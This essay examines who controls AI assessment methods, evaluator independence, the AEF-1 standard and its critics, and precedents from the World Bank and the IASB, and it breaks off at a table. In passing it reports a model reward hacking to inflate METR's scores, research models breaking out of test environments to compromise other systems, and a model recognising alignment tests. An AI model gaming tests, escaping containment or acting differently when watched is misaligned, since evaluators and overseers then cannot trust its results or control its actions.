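# Who sets the methods for assessing AI, and how changes to them should be published

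## What an assessment method is and why its control matters

An assessment method, or methodology, is the full set of choices that determines how an AI system, or the company behind it, receives a score, rank, grade or pass. Buyers use these results to compare products, regulators and insurers check them for signs of danger, and developers cite them when they release a model. Somebody has to choose what to test and how to count the answers, and a different choice can change the result even when the system has not changed.

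The field has no settled vocabulary. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), which proposes outside audits of the leading developers, uses "evaluation" for any activity that measures or characterises a system or the organisation that runs it. It uses "verification" for checking whether a specific claim is true, and "assessment" for any activity that includes evaluation or verification. In that sense, a public leaderboard and a confidential audit are both assessments, and both depend on a method.

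### The parts of a method

A method has seven parts: the quality to be measured, the tasks or indicators, the test conditions, the scoring, the weighting, the thresholds and the reporting rules.

The quality to be measured seems obvious, so it is easy to get wrong. A high score on GPQA, a well-regarded set of graduate-level science questions, shows that a model can answer hard science questions. But Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) found that people often use GPQA scores to support inflated claims about AI reasoning. Its policy brief recommends asking exactly what someone claims, what they tested, and whether the two match.

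Tasks are the questions a system has to answer or the jobs it has to do. An assessment of a company uses indicators in place of tasks. Small features of a task can matter a good deal. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* gives the example of a general-knowledge test that asks who the current Prime Minister of Canada is. The question favours knowledge of one region, and its right answer changes over time. It may still belong in the test, but readers need to know it is there.

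The test conditions include the prompts, the tools a model may use, the budget of time or computation, and the "harness", the software that lets a model work through a task in many steps. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which models attack simulated computer networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the largest budget tested. Scores on this test therefore depend on the budget as well as the model.

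Scoring is the rule that turns what a system did into a number. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a person. The first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers then found that some of the successes came from reward hacking, meaning the model had exploited a shortcut in the task or the scorer instead of doing the work. According to OpenAI, METR's estimate fell by more than half, to about 6 hours, once those successes no longer counted. Many assessors also use a judge model, an AI model that scores another model's answers. The judge's version and prompt are then part of the scoring too.

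Weighting determines how much each component counts in a combined result. An index that averages a coding test and a science test gives each a weight of one half, even if nobody discussed the weights. A single test can also weight topics implicitly. If 70 of 100 questions concern chemistry and each question is worth one point, chemistry has a weight of 70%.

A threshold is the score that triggers a decision. Suppose a developer promises stronger safeguards once a model completes half of a set of virology tasks. A model that completes 48% of the tasks would not require them, but it would if the threshold were 45%.

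Reporting rules determine what an assessor must publish alongside a result and what the assessor may leave out. For example, they determine whether the assessor must report statistical uncertainty. In an example from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%, which is roughly the range of scores to expect on other questions of the same sort. The same calculation for a model with 87 correct answers gives about 79% to 92%. The two ranges overlap widely, so the four-point gap may be chance. An assessor who publishes only the two scores is also following a reporting rule, but a poor one, because it leaves out this uncertainty.

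### Four kinds of assessment

A benchmark index combines several tests into one figure so that people can compare systems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, publishes a prominent one. The comparison is fair only if every system is tested under the same conditions, or at least under conditions chosen in advance on equal terms. When systems perform similarly, the weight given to each test often determines which one ranks higher.

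A dangerous-capability evaluation has another purpose, which is to find out whether a model could do serious harm, for instance by carrying out a cyberattack. The assessor therefore needs to see the model's strongest credible performance. Testing every model under identical conditions can be the wrong choice here, because a standard harness may lack a feature that a particular model needs. OpenAI reports that in its own cyber tests, GPT-5.5 did better when the harness preserved the relevant context during a long run, so a test without that feature would have understated what the model can do. A method that works well for an index may therefore make a model seem less dangerous than it is.

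An audit against criteria is a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims. The auditor concludes whether the claims are accurate or whether the organisation meets a standard. The source of the criteria matters because a company can satisfy its own safety policy and still fall short of good practice elsewhere. Audits also differ in how much confidence they provide. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels", the top two of which they regard as not yet feasible. Auditors rely more on what the company supplies at the lower levels, and could rule out significant deception by the company at the highest.

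A company rating grades AI developers, often on published evidence. An example is the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks. One of its indicators is whether outsiders test a company's models for safety before release. The institute collected evidence for this indicator, including what access testers had and whether the developer stored their inputs and outputs. A model's test scores would not show either of these facts, and raters must still judge how much weight to give them.

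### Who does what

All four kinds of assessment have the same five roles. The methodology body is the committee or organisation with the authority to adopt and change the method. The assessor applies the method and reports a result. The assessed party is the company whose system or conduct is assessed. The accreditor checks that assessors are competent and sufficiently independent, and can withdraw its approval. The user relies on the result when buying, insuring or regulating a product.

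In AI, one organisation often fills several of these roles. A developer that tests its own model against its own safety framework is the methodology body, the assessor and the assessed party. If it relies on the result when deciding to release the model, it is also a user. This arrangement is common. According to the Frontier Model Forum (2025), an association of leading developers, internal teams typically assess a model's capabilities and then its safeguards, and outside assessors may complement that work. METR also combines two roles, since it designs the time-horizon method and applies it to other organisations' models. This is less troubling because METR has no product of its own to favour. It does have discretion, however, as the scoring of GPT-5.4 shows, and readers have to trust how it uses that discretion.

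Outsiders sometimes examine the method itself. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from November 2026, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Transluce, a research organisation, will judge how well those tests capture the behaviour. The tests remain OpenAI's, so Transluce can criticise them but has no authority to change them.

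The accreditor is the role that AI mostly lacks. Brundage and colleagues recommend an accreditation programme for auditors and, above it, an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit listed companies in the United States.

### The same scores, a different winner

Whoever controls an assessment method can change how systems rank. Suppose an index publishes a weighted average of two tests. System X scores 80 on the first and 50 on the second, while System Y scores 60 and 66, so the choice of weights determines which system ranks higher.

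| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Weights 50% and 50% | Weights 30% and 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 80 | 50 | 65 | 59 |
| System Y | 60 | 66 | 63 | 64.2 |

With equal weights, X leads 65 to 63. With weights of 30% and 70%, Y leads 64.2 to 59. Neither system changed, and nobody ran a new test. If the index had a pass mark of 60, X would also have gone from a pass to a fail.

The reversal does not take so large a shift. If *w* is the weight of the first test, X's average is 50 + 30*w* and Y's is 66 − 6*w*. The two are equal when *w* is 4/9, or about 44.4%. Cutting the first test's weight from 50% to 45% leaves X narrowly ahead, and cutting it to 44% puts Y in front. Either set of weights might have an honest defence: equal weights are simple, and the second test may be closer to what users need. (Had X scored higher on both tests, no choice of weights could have put Y ahead. Control over weights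 matters where systems have different strengths, which is common.)

A customer who sees only the new ranking will probably conclude that Y has improved. To avoid that mistake, the customer needs to know who is allowed to change the method, how much of it outsiders can see, and how they find out when it changes.

Authority over changes covers both revisions and corrections. A revision is a deliberate change of method, such as the new weights. A correction repairs a mistake in the method or in its application, as when somebody typed 30% where the committee had agreed on 50%. The old result remains valid under the old rules after a revision, but a correction means it was wrong, and people who acted on it may have a grievance.

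Transparency also comes in two forms. Procedural transparency is openness about rules, decisions, funding, assessors and scoring. Item-level transparency is openness about the individual questions or tasks. Anybody with the four scores and the weights could check the index above without seeing the questions. This matters because assessors often have good reason to keep a held-out test set, a stock of secret items that developers cannot use to train or tune their systems. Secrecy about the rules needs a separate justification. Sometimes outsiders can see almost nothing. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got beyond their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. Holz, in *Who checks what AI can do?*, credits the companies for reporting these events but points out that no outsider could have discovered, reproduced or verified them.

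The third question is how people learn of a change. The basic unit here is the version, a fixed state of a method that has its own identifier and date and that nobody alters after release. Its effective date is the day it starts to apply to new assessments. A change notice is a public statement of what the methodology body changed, when and why, who made the change, and how it affects results. Notices matter most for material changes, those that could alter a result, a ranking or a pass/fail decision enough to matter to a user. The size of an edit is a poor guide to whether it is material. In the example, cutting one weight by five percentage points did not change the ranking, but cutting it by six reversed the order.

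A bridge study measures the effect of a change in method by testing the same systems under the old and new versions. For the invented index, this takes a minute's arithmetic on existing scores. When the tasks or test conditions change, assessors have to run the systems again, which costs money and may be impossible if a developer has withdrawn an old model.

### Methods, standards, laws and codes of conduct

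An assessment method is easily confused with related documents such as technical standards, which are agreed specifications that many organisations can adopt. A standard may contain a method, or it may only set conditions for those who use one, as the AEF-1 standard does. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, cites AEF-1's terms as an example of how to codify conditions for credible evaluation, including independence and openness about methods. An assessor who met every condition in the letter would still have to choose the tasks and the token budget.

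A law creates duties and powers. Legislators can order an assessment without specifying how to carry it out. Ho, Martin and Tagal (2026) describe a similar situation in the United States, where existing law already provides a mandate and authority for rigorous evaluation of AI, but the practice remains limited. A code of conduct is a promise about behaviour. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, is closer to a code of conduct.

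These instruments also differ in how easily they change. Changing a law takes a legislature, and changing a standard usually takes agreement among many parties, but a small team can change a benchmark's scoring in an afternoon. If a law or contract refers to the score, the team has also changed what it requires in practice, perhaps without intending to.

### Why the question is pressing in late 2026

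Outside assessors are getting a much larger role. In July, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) still described safety testing as dependent on developers' voluntary cooperation. In September leading companies promised outsiders "employee-like" access, and some began to place "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a developer but belong to another organisation. Anthropic and the consultancy Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for this work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) reports that the company began giving a METR team employee-like access in October. OpenAI followed in November with a pilot involving METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Leaders of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have also discussed an industry standards body. CalMatters' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from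 killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory audits.

Evaluators who have access still need a method. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report, and that the question of how to fund them is unsettled. OpenAI also told NPR that embedded evaluations currently have no standards (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Critics in the same story object that the assessors have a narrow scope and cannot read the company's internal messages.

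The science is also young, and some evaluators told NPR in September that it lags behind what people ask of it. Participants in a workshop summarised by Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) concluded that many existing practices are poorly suited to agentic AI, meaning systems that act on their own over long periods. One difficulty is that models can recognise a test. Apollo Research checked whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. The model answered correctly, which is reassuring. But in 52% of those runs, its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it recognised an alignment test, against 0% of the comparison runs. This makes it harder to say how the model would behave when it doesn't suspect a test.

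Assessors who find problems of this kind should revise their methods, probably often. Users will then have to distinguish revisions that fix a weak test from those that happen to suit the company being assessed, and they cannot do this from the published score alone.

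## What makes a methodology body independent

A methodology body is independent if nobody with a stake in the results can steer its decisions, and if outsiders have good reason to believe this. When the scores alone do not show why a method changed, outsiders can still ask who decided on the change and what they stood to gain or lose.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes a practical test from METR's conflict-of-interest policy. METR's staff write down the full details of any potential conflict, imagine publishing them, and ask whether a reasonable outsider would have "materially less trust in the assessment". The test is sensible, but it gives a single answer for each assessment, and a body can be independent of a company in one respect while seriously compromised in another. Its ties to the company can come through ownership, funding, employment, the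 appointment of its members, access, and control over publication.

### The ties between a body and the companies it assesses

A company that owns an assessor can replace the assessor's managers, and an assessor who owns shares in the company loses money if a bad report lowers the share price. Under Anthropic's criteria, outside evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally.

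Conflicts of interest over funding are harder to avoid, because skilled testing is expensive and the companies under test have most of the money. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) describes one approach. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, generally asks the companies it works for to pay a fair market price. It refuses jobs where the pay depends on the outcome, takes no other grants or investments from companies it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and recuses staff who have a financial interest in them. METR, by contrast, took no payment from Anthropic for a recent assessment, although Anthropic supplied free tokens (in effect, free use of its models), according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

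An assessor depends on its funders whether or not it charges the companies it assesses. Only a few companies build frontier models, so a paid assessor that loses one client loses a large part of its market, and an unpaid one has to find donors. Credit rating agencies have a similar conflict, since bond issuers pay for their own ratings. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier companies pool money in a common assessment fund, with the Frontier Model Forum providing the initial money. No single company could then cut off funding to an assessor that had displeased it. But the Forum is the companies' own association, so somebody else would have to decide who gets the money.

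Employment includes past and future jobs as well as present ones. A person who left a developer last year may still have friends or shares there, and a person who hopes to work there next year has a reason not to offend it. Bak-Coleman describes staff moving freely between AI companies, the charities that fund work on AI risk, and the organisations that evaluate the companies. Some of these ties are social and do not appear on a payroll. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

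Independence also depends on who appoints the decision-makers. If a developer nominates a committee member and can decline to renew the appointment, that member has something to lose even without owning shares. The same applies to the choice of assessor. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) complains that AI safety claims still rest entirely on tests that companies produce or on outside assessors whom the companies select. It proposes a clearinghouse to handle accreditation and funding. Brundage and colleagues worry that companies will shop around for a favourable auditor, and they recommend standard terms of engagement to make this harder.

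AI probably differs from most other fields in how much assessors depend on the company for access. A car tester can buy a car, but nobody can buy an unreleased model or a developer's internal records. Gyges argues that METR has no authority over Anthropic that Anthropic can't revoke, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check on the company. The conclusion goes further than the premise, because an assessor whom a company expels can still tell the public, which would do the company some harm. But the premise is hard to dispute as long as access is voluntary. Legal powers would change that. Future of Life Institute (2026) commented in April on draft European rules under which the European Commission could demand access to model weights and hosting infrastructure, at every level that a provider gives its own employees. An evaluator working under such rules would not need to stay on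 good terms with the company to finish the job.

### Who controls publication

METR's work in 2026 shows how much the terms of publication can vary even for one assessor. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR wrote a private report for each company. According to backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, a repost of METR's announcement, the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR disclosed. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

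Anthropic had far more power over an October review of one section of its own risk report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, disclose that Anthropic could redact any part of their text or veto its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. After Anthropic's feedback, they made minor wording changes and improved some of their methodology. This may well have made the review better, but it also gave the assessed party some influence, however small, over the method.

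The terms were better for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) about two weeks later, in November, but the outcome was worse. Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that information had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. METR could also share its highest-level conclusions freely. But Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did so to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. Although METR received no payment from Anthropic, it still could not show readers most of its best evidence.

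The right to describe one's own constraints is valuable in this position. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency". Six of Apollo's staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI has agreed that they can publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. Without this information, readers may be unable to tell a narrow assessment from a thorough one. If they know that an assessor could not see the training records, for example, they can discount its conclusions about training.

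### Setting a method and applying it

An independent assessor may rely on a measure that someone else designed. METR's November assessment concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate. According to Bot Mutiny, this conclusion rests on AECI, Anthropic's own version of a public index that merges many benchmarks into one scale. Scores on AECI have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than those of its rivals.

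If the scale overrates recent models or underrates old ones, the result will contain that error even if the assessor is honest and no company distorts the analysis. METR addressed this by trying other analysis choices, which gave a range of 1.1 to 2.9, and by reporting the figure that fitted less well. That is good practice in applying a method, but it doesn't mean METR set the scale.

A benchmark score may not be independent even when the questions are. For example, a university group with no ties to industry may write a benchmark, which a developer then runs on its own model with a token budget and harness it chose itself.

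Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, point out that developing an evaluation and conducting one are sometimes hard to separate. For example, when reviewers decided which of GPT-5.4's successes counted as reward hacking in METR's scoring, they were both applying a rule and settling what it meant. A company that makes such decisions has a conflict of interest. Abdu and Jacobs, in *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor*, note that the companies that create AI also play a key role in designing and marketing its evaluations, and they see this as shifting power over AI policy.

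The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, takes a more relaxed position. It accepts that outside assessments can add "robust methodological independence", but only "where appropriate", and its members decide when that is. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define metrics and criteria themselves instead of validating the approach a company has already chosen. Their position is stronger, because an assessor who can only run the company's tests is likely to miss problems the company didn't think of.

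### AEF-1 and its checklist

AEF-1 ("Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations") is the closest thing the field has to a common rule on these matters. The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, wrote the document, which is about 19 pages long and ends with a checklist for evaluators to complete.

*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) quotes two independence requirements from AEF-1. The company that provides the system must not have exercised "organizational or financial control over the evaluator". For ties short of control, the evaluator must have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", including any equity stake that a competitor of the provider holds in the evaluator and any evaluation staff who also work for the provider or a direct competitor.

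An evaluator can therefore have conflicts and still comply with AEF-1, so long as it reports them. Compliance means only that the evaluator meets minimum conditions, and a buyer who treats it as a certificate of independence is reading too much into it.

METR included the checklist in its Frontier Risk Report and used it again in the November assessment of Anthropic. The AI Evaluator Forum also lists Transluce and SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce applied AEF-1 to an evaluation of how models behave in mental-health conversations, and SecureBio works on biological risks. All three evaluators fill in their own answers.

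METR and Transluce are members of the Forum, so some of the organisations that wrote the test of an evaluator's independence also have to pass it. The methodology body and the assessed party are therefore the same. This does not make the conditions wrong, and evaluators know better than most where a company can apply pressure. But evaluators object to the same arrangement when AI developers write their own tests, and this overlap gives an outside critic's list of omissions some extra weight.

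### The open letter on embedded evaluators

The Forum's letter of September 18, 2026 came a few days after the leading companies promised to let evaluators work inside them. Its five conditions are stricter than AEF-1 on some ties to companies. The signatories want no frontier AI company, whether the one under assessment or a competitor, to own or govern an evaluator. They also want evaluators to have no other significant commercial business with the companies, keep full editorial control, and accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Ordinary fees are allowed, so Apollo's policy would be acceptable.

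The condition on retaliation matters most to anybody who sets methods. Signatories want to protect evaluators from retaliation for choosing "reasonable evaluation methods" that turn out to be unflattering, or for reaching unflattering conclusions. They mention reliable funding, even after bad news, and protection from retaliatory lawsuits. Companies would also have to embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report where they disagree with each other or with the company's staff, which would limit the damage from one evaluator's undisclosed conflict of interest.

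The letter allows redactions from published material only to protect intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security or public safety, and it requires the process to have a time limit. These terms might not have changed much in November, because Anthropic's stated reason, keeping useful information from other developers, could fit under intellectual property. Limiting the reasons works only if someone other than the company decides whether a reason applies, and the letter does not name anyone to do that.

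GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, which appeared three days after the letter, recommends that assessments be continuous and that evaluators publish detailed reports at least quarterly. A fixed schedule makes it harder for a company to delay a bad report until after a product launch. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives a warning that applies to all such terms, which is that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings carry little weight in actual decisions about development.

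### Bak-Coleman's criticisms

Bak-Coleman's first post, in November, was about the Forum's members and their ties to AI money. Some people involved in the Forum replied by pointing to AEF-1, which Bak-Coleman attacked in a second post on December 3. The second post's specific complaints are more useful than its general one, which is that the Forum ignored decades of work on conflicts of interest in other fields: nearly all of AEF-1's 39 references concern AI, and about a third are self-citations.

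AEF-1 has no look-back period. Its question about employment covers only people who "simultaneously work for" the provider or a competitor, so an evaluator who resigned from the company last month, or who has a job offer from it, can truthfully answer no. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, treats competing interests as relevant if they occurred in the 48 months before an author submits a manuscript. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator on METR's November assessment was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and that the checklist still recorded "No". That answer was correct because the question doesn't cover job talks. However, Bak-Coleman's link for this goes to the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR had told its readers about the talks without a prompt from the checklist.

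This criticism is the easiest to accept, because a look-back period only adds a line to a form. Brundage and colleagues, including co-authors at METR, Transluce and Apollo, had already gone further in January by recommending cooling-off periods for anyone who moves between industry and audit work, in either direction.

AEF-1 prohibits control by the company under assessment, but a competitor could control the evaluator without breaking that clause. OpenAI, for example, could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic, and the evaluator would only have to disclose OpenAI's stake. Bak-Coleman compares this with the rules that the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology use for their clinical guidelines. Under those rules, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a drug or device that competes with one under discussion. The member may join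 the discussion but may not vote on the recommendations the tie affects.

Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models. Anthropic invested in it in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. An investment does not by itself give Anthropic control over Goodfire, and Bak-Coleman acknowledges that nothing in the public announcements shows that it has any. If Anthropic still holds the stake, disclosure seems the right minimum, but a controlling stake would call for more. The Forum's letter is better than its standard on this point.

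AEF-1 covers direct equity held by a spouse, a spousal equivalent or a dependant, so an evaluator could give shares to a sibling without having to report them on the checklist. The Forum has a better precedent for this limit than Bak-Coleman acknowledges. The US Securities and Exchange Commission covers the same relatives when it prohibits auditors from investing directly in their clients. It adds parents and siblings for other matters, such as a relative holding a senior financial post at the client. More importantly, the Commission prohibits the shareholding, while AEF-1 asks evaluators to disclose it. Gyges would go further, and notes that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally have a conflict. That standard would disqualify many evaluators, because people in the field often share offices and friends.

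Future access is the deepest problem. An evaluator who hopes to be invited to assess the next model has a reason to go easy on this one, and no disclosure form can record that motive. Medical rules help less here because guideline panel members can read published trials without asking the manufacturer. Bak-Coleman is right that AEF-1 cannot address this kind of pressure, but neither can any other disclosure standard. The remedy is to change the terms of access, either through long contracts that a company cannot end because of a finding or through powers like those in the European draft.

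The last complaint is that donors can hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies while funding an evaluator through a charity. In the November post, Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and links to the World Health Organization's 2017 statement on a smoke-free foundation that Philip Morris had funded. The comparison is fair with regard to public trust but weaker as evidence of bias, because a tobacco company paying for research on tobacco is a more direct tie than an investor paying for research through a charity, and many of the charities in question exist to warn about AI. A chart of connections shows where influence could be exerted, and Bak-Coleman says the argument is about structure and perception, not individuals' conduct. Disclosing major donors' holdings would let readers judge for themselves.

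### How much independence is feasible

A strict rule against financial and personal ties could leave a methodology body with independent members who can't tell a good test from a bad one. Few people understand frontier models well, and most of them have worked for a developer, taken money from a donor with AI investments, or lived with someone who did. Anthropic's list of what evaluators need includes both expertise and independence.

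Assessment teams are small. METR's November assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks. If one evaluator on a team that size steps aside because of job talks, the team may lose much of its knowledge of the company.

This is a good argument for tolerating ties, but not for leaving them off the form. Most of what Bak-Coleman asks for is disclosure, and a 48-month look-back would not remove any experts. The cardiologists' rule is also a workable compromise for a methodology body, because a member who used to work for a developer can explain how its models behave and then leave the vote on the pass mark to others.

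Disclosing conflicts of interest has limits. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of a jar of coins with help from advisers, some of whom earned more when the estimate was too high. Those advisers gave more inflated advice when they had to disclose their incentive, and the people they advised did not discount the advice enough. A methodology body therefore shouldn't rely only on a published list of conflicts, and recusal is safer for decisions that could change who passes.

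Publishing the evidence also reduces reliance on any one person's independence. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods yet for measuring whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that standards cannot develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgment. If the evidence is public, an assessor with a conflict of interest can still make a biased argument, but a rival can answer it. This helps little where the company has redacted the evidence.

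### The World Bank's Doing Business ranking

The history of the World Bank's *Doing Business* report suggests that a checklist for individual evaluators would miss who owns the methodology body. The report, first published in 2003, came to rank 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a firm. One indicator counted the days it took to register a company. Governments cared a great deal about their rank, and some made a higher one an official goal. The Bank wrote the method, collected the data and calculated the results. Governments own the Bank, so the assessed parties owned the methodology body.

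The first big dispute was about method. Chile dropped from 34th in the 2014 edition to 57th in the 2017 edition, while the Bank was adding and redefining several indicators. In January 2018 the Bank's chief economist, Paul Romer, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the changes had given a misleading impression of Chile, and apologised to the country. Many people suspected a political motive, because Chile's rank had tended to fall under the left-wing president Michelle Bachelet and rise under the conservative Sebastián Piñera. Romer soon clarified that he was not alleging one, and left the post later that month. Outside reviewers hired by the Bank found no evidence of manipulation against Chile.

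Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, recalculated the World Bank's rankings with a consistent set of indicators and countries, and most of Chile's movement disappeared. They could do this because the Bank had published its method and data. Their recalculation showed how much of Chile's fall came from changes in Chile and how much from changes the Bank had made, which no inquiry into motives could have established.

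Openness helped much less in the second scandal. Staff reported data irregularities internally in June 2020, and the Bank suspended the report that August. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the Bank's board, found that China would have ranked 85th in the 2018 edition on the draft figures. The Bank was seeking more capital from its members at the time and expected China to play a key role. Under pressure from senior management, the team considered several changes to the method, including adding Hong Kong's results to China's. In the end, staff altered individual data points, and China ranked 78th, as it had the year before. WilmerHale also found improper changes to Saudi Arabia's data in the 2020 edition.

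The Bank published WilmerHale's report in September 2021 and closed *Doing Business* at the same time. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017 and by then head of the International Monetary Fund, disputed the findings about her role. The Fund's board concluded that the information it had reviewed did not conclusively show that she had acted improperly.

Several ties compromised the ranking at once. China was a part-owner of the Bank and a likely source of new capital. The people who compiled the ranking worked for managers who wanted that capital and had a say over what the team published. The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, on how to improve the business conditions it ranked. The analysts who changed the numbers could have completed a form like AEF-1's truthfully and declared almost nothing, because the pressure came from their employer rather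 than from personal investments or family connections.

An outsider also could not have caught the changes by checking the calculations, because the altered data went through the published method correctly and produced the published rank. Finding the problem required the original answers and a record of who had changed them, which only people inside the Bank had. The published methods made it possible to see what the revisions had done to Chile, but the changes to China's data came to light only because staff were willing to complain.

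The successor, Business Ready or B-READY, first appeared in October 2024 and covered 50 economies. The Bank publishes detailed data so that others can reproduce the scores, and a public manual sets out how staff collect, check and approve the data. B-READY draws on surveys of firms as well as the judgment of local experts. It has no single overall ranking, so governments have no overall rank to lobby for, although they can still care about their scores on particular topics. These safeguards make a quiet change harder to hide and less rewarding. But the governments that B-READY assesses still own the Bank, and B-READY's staff still answer to the Bank's management.

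## How a methodology committee is set up and decides

A methodology body needs rules for making decisions as well as protection from the companies it assesses. Members with no conflicts of interest could still change a pass mark without notice, give no reason, and apply it to earlier results. The procedures of the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB), which writes the accounting standards that more than 140 jurisdictions require, are probably the best-documented precedent for such rules.

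### The choices in order

Suppose several research groups set up a committee to govern a test of whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The founders first have to write a mandate that gives the committee clear authority over the tasks, the scoring and the pass mark, and specifies whether its staff can repair a broken task without asking. If the mandate omits the pass mark, somebody else will set it, possibly the developer under test.

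The founders then choose the number and mix of members. A committee of five can meet at short notice, but if two members step aside because of conflicts of interest, two people form a majority of the remaining three. A committee of 30 avoids this problem, but its meetings are hard to schedule. The members should include people who understand how models work, people who run tests, and people who rely on the results. This last group is usually the hardest to recruit, because any one rule matters less to a hospital that buys AI than to a developer.

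Members who hope for reappointment have a reason to please whoever appoints them, so one long term is safer than a series of short ones. The drawback is that someone who understood the best AI models of 2022 may not understand those of 2026. With staggered terms, the committee can bring in a few new people each year while keeping others who know its earlier decisions. It also needs a recusal rule that sets out who decides whether a member has a conflict, and whether a recused member still counts towards the majority.

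A chair who controls the agenda can keep a weak test in use by never scheduling a debate about it. The committee can prevent this by letting anyone propose a change and answering serious proposals in public. If it takes up a proposal, it should publish a draft with the exact wording and an estimate of the effect on results. The comment period has to be long enough for a small university group, not just a company with a policy department, to try out the change.

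Requiring more votes to change a method allows fewer members to block a change. If a committee has *n* members and a change needs *s* votes, *n* − *s* + 1 members can block it. On a committee of 14, seven members can block a change that needs a simple majority of eight, but six can block one that needs nine votes. The higher threshold protects the method from a narrow majority that wants to weaken it, but it also makes it harder to replace a test that has become too easy. Companies that already pass such a test would need only six friendly members to keep it.

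When the committee publishes its reasons after the vote, outsiders can check whether it answered the main objections, and published dissents show them the best case on the other side. An effective date gives assessors time to adapt their software, and in a later review people can check whether the change did what the committee expected. People who think the committee acted wrongly need somewhere to appeal. The founders can allow appeals only against the way the committee reached its decision, or also against the decision itself, in which case whoever hears the appeals has the final say over the method.

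### How the accounting board changed the rules on leases

The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) decides how companies report their transactions as profits and debts. It belongs to the IFRS Foundation, a nonprofit whose trustees appoint up to 14 board members. Members come from auditing, business, investment, regulation and universities, and the trustees have to balance membership across the regions of the world. Most members work full time and must give up other jobs. Members serve an initial term of five years, which the trustees can renew once. A Monitoring Board, made up mainly of securities regulators, approves the choice of trustees.

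The board used this procedure to change how companies account for leases. Airlines and retailers used to keep many leased aircraft and shops off their balance sheets, even when they had committed to years of rent. The board estimated that listed companies had about $3.3 trillion of lease commitments, more than 85% of them off the balance sheet. Its new standard, IFRS 16, required companies to record nearly all leases as assets and debts. A retailer's reported debt could therefore jump on the day it adopted the standard, without any new borrowing.

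The table compares the dates of the lease project with the rules in the IFRS Foundation's current *Due Process Handbook* (2026). The board followed earlier editions, but the main steps were much the same.

| Step | Lease project | Current rule |
|---|---|---|
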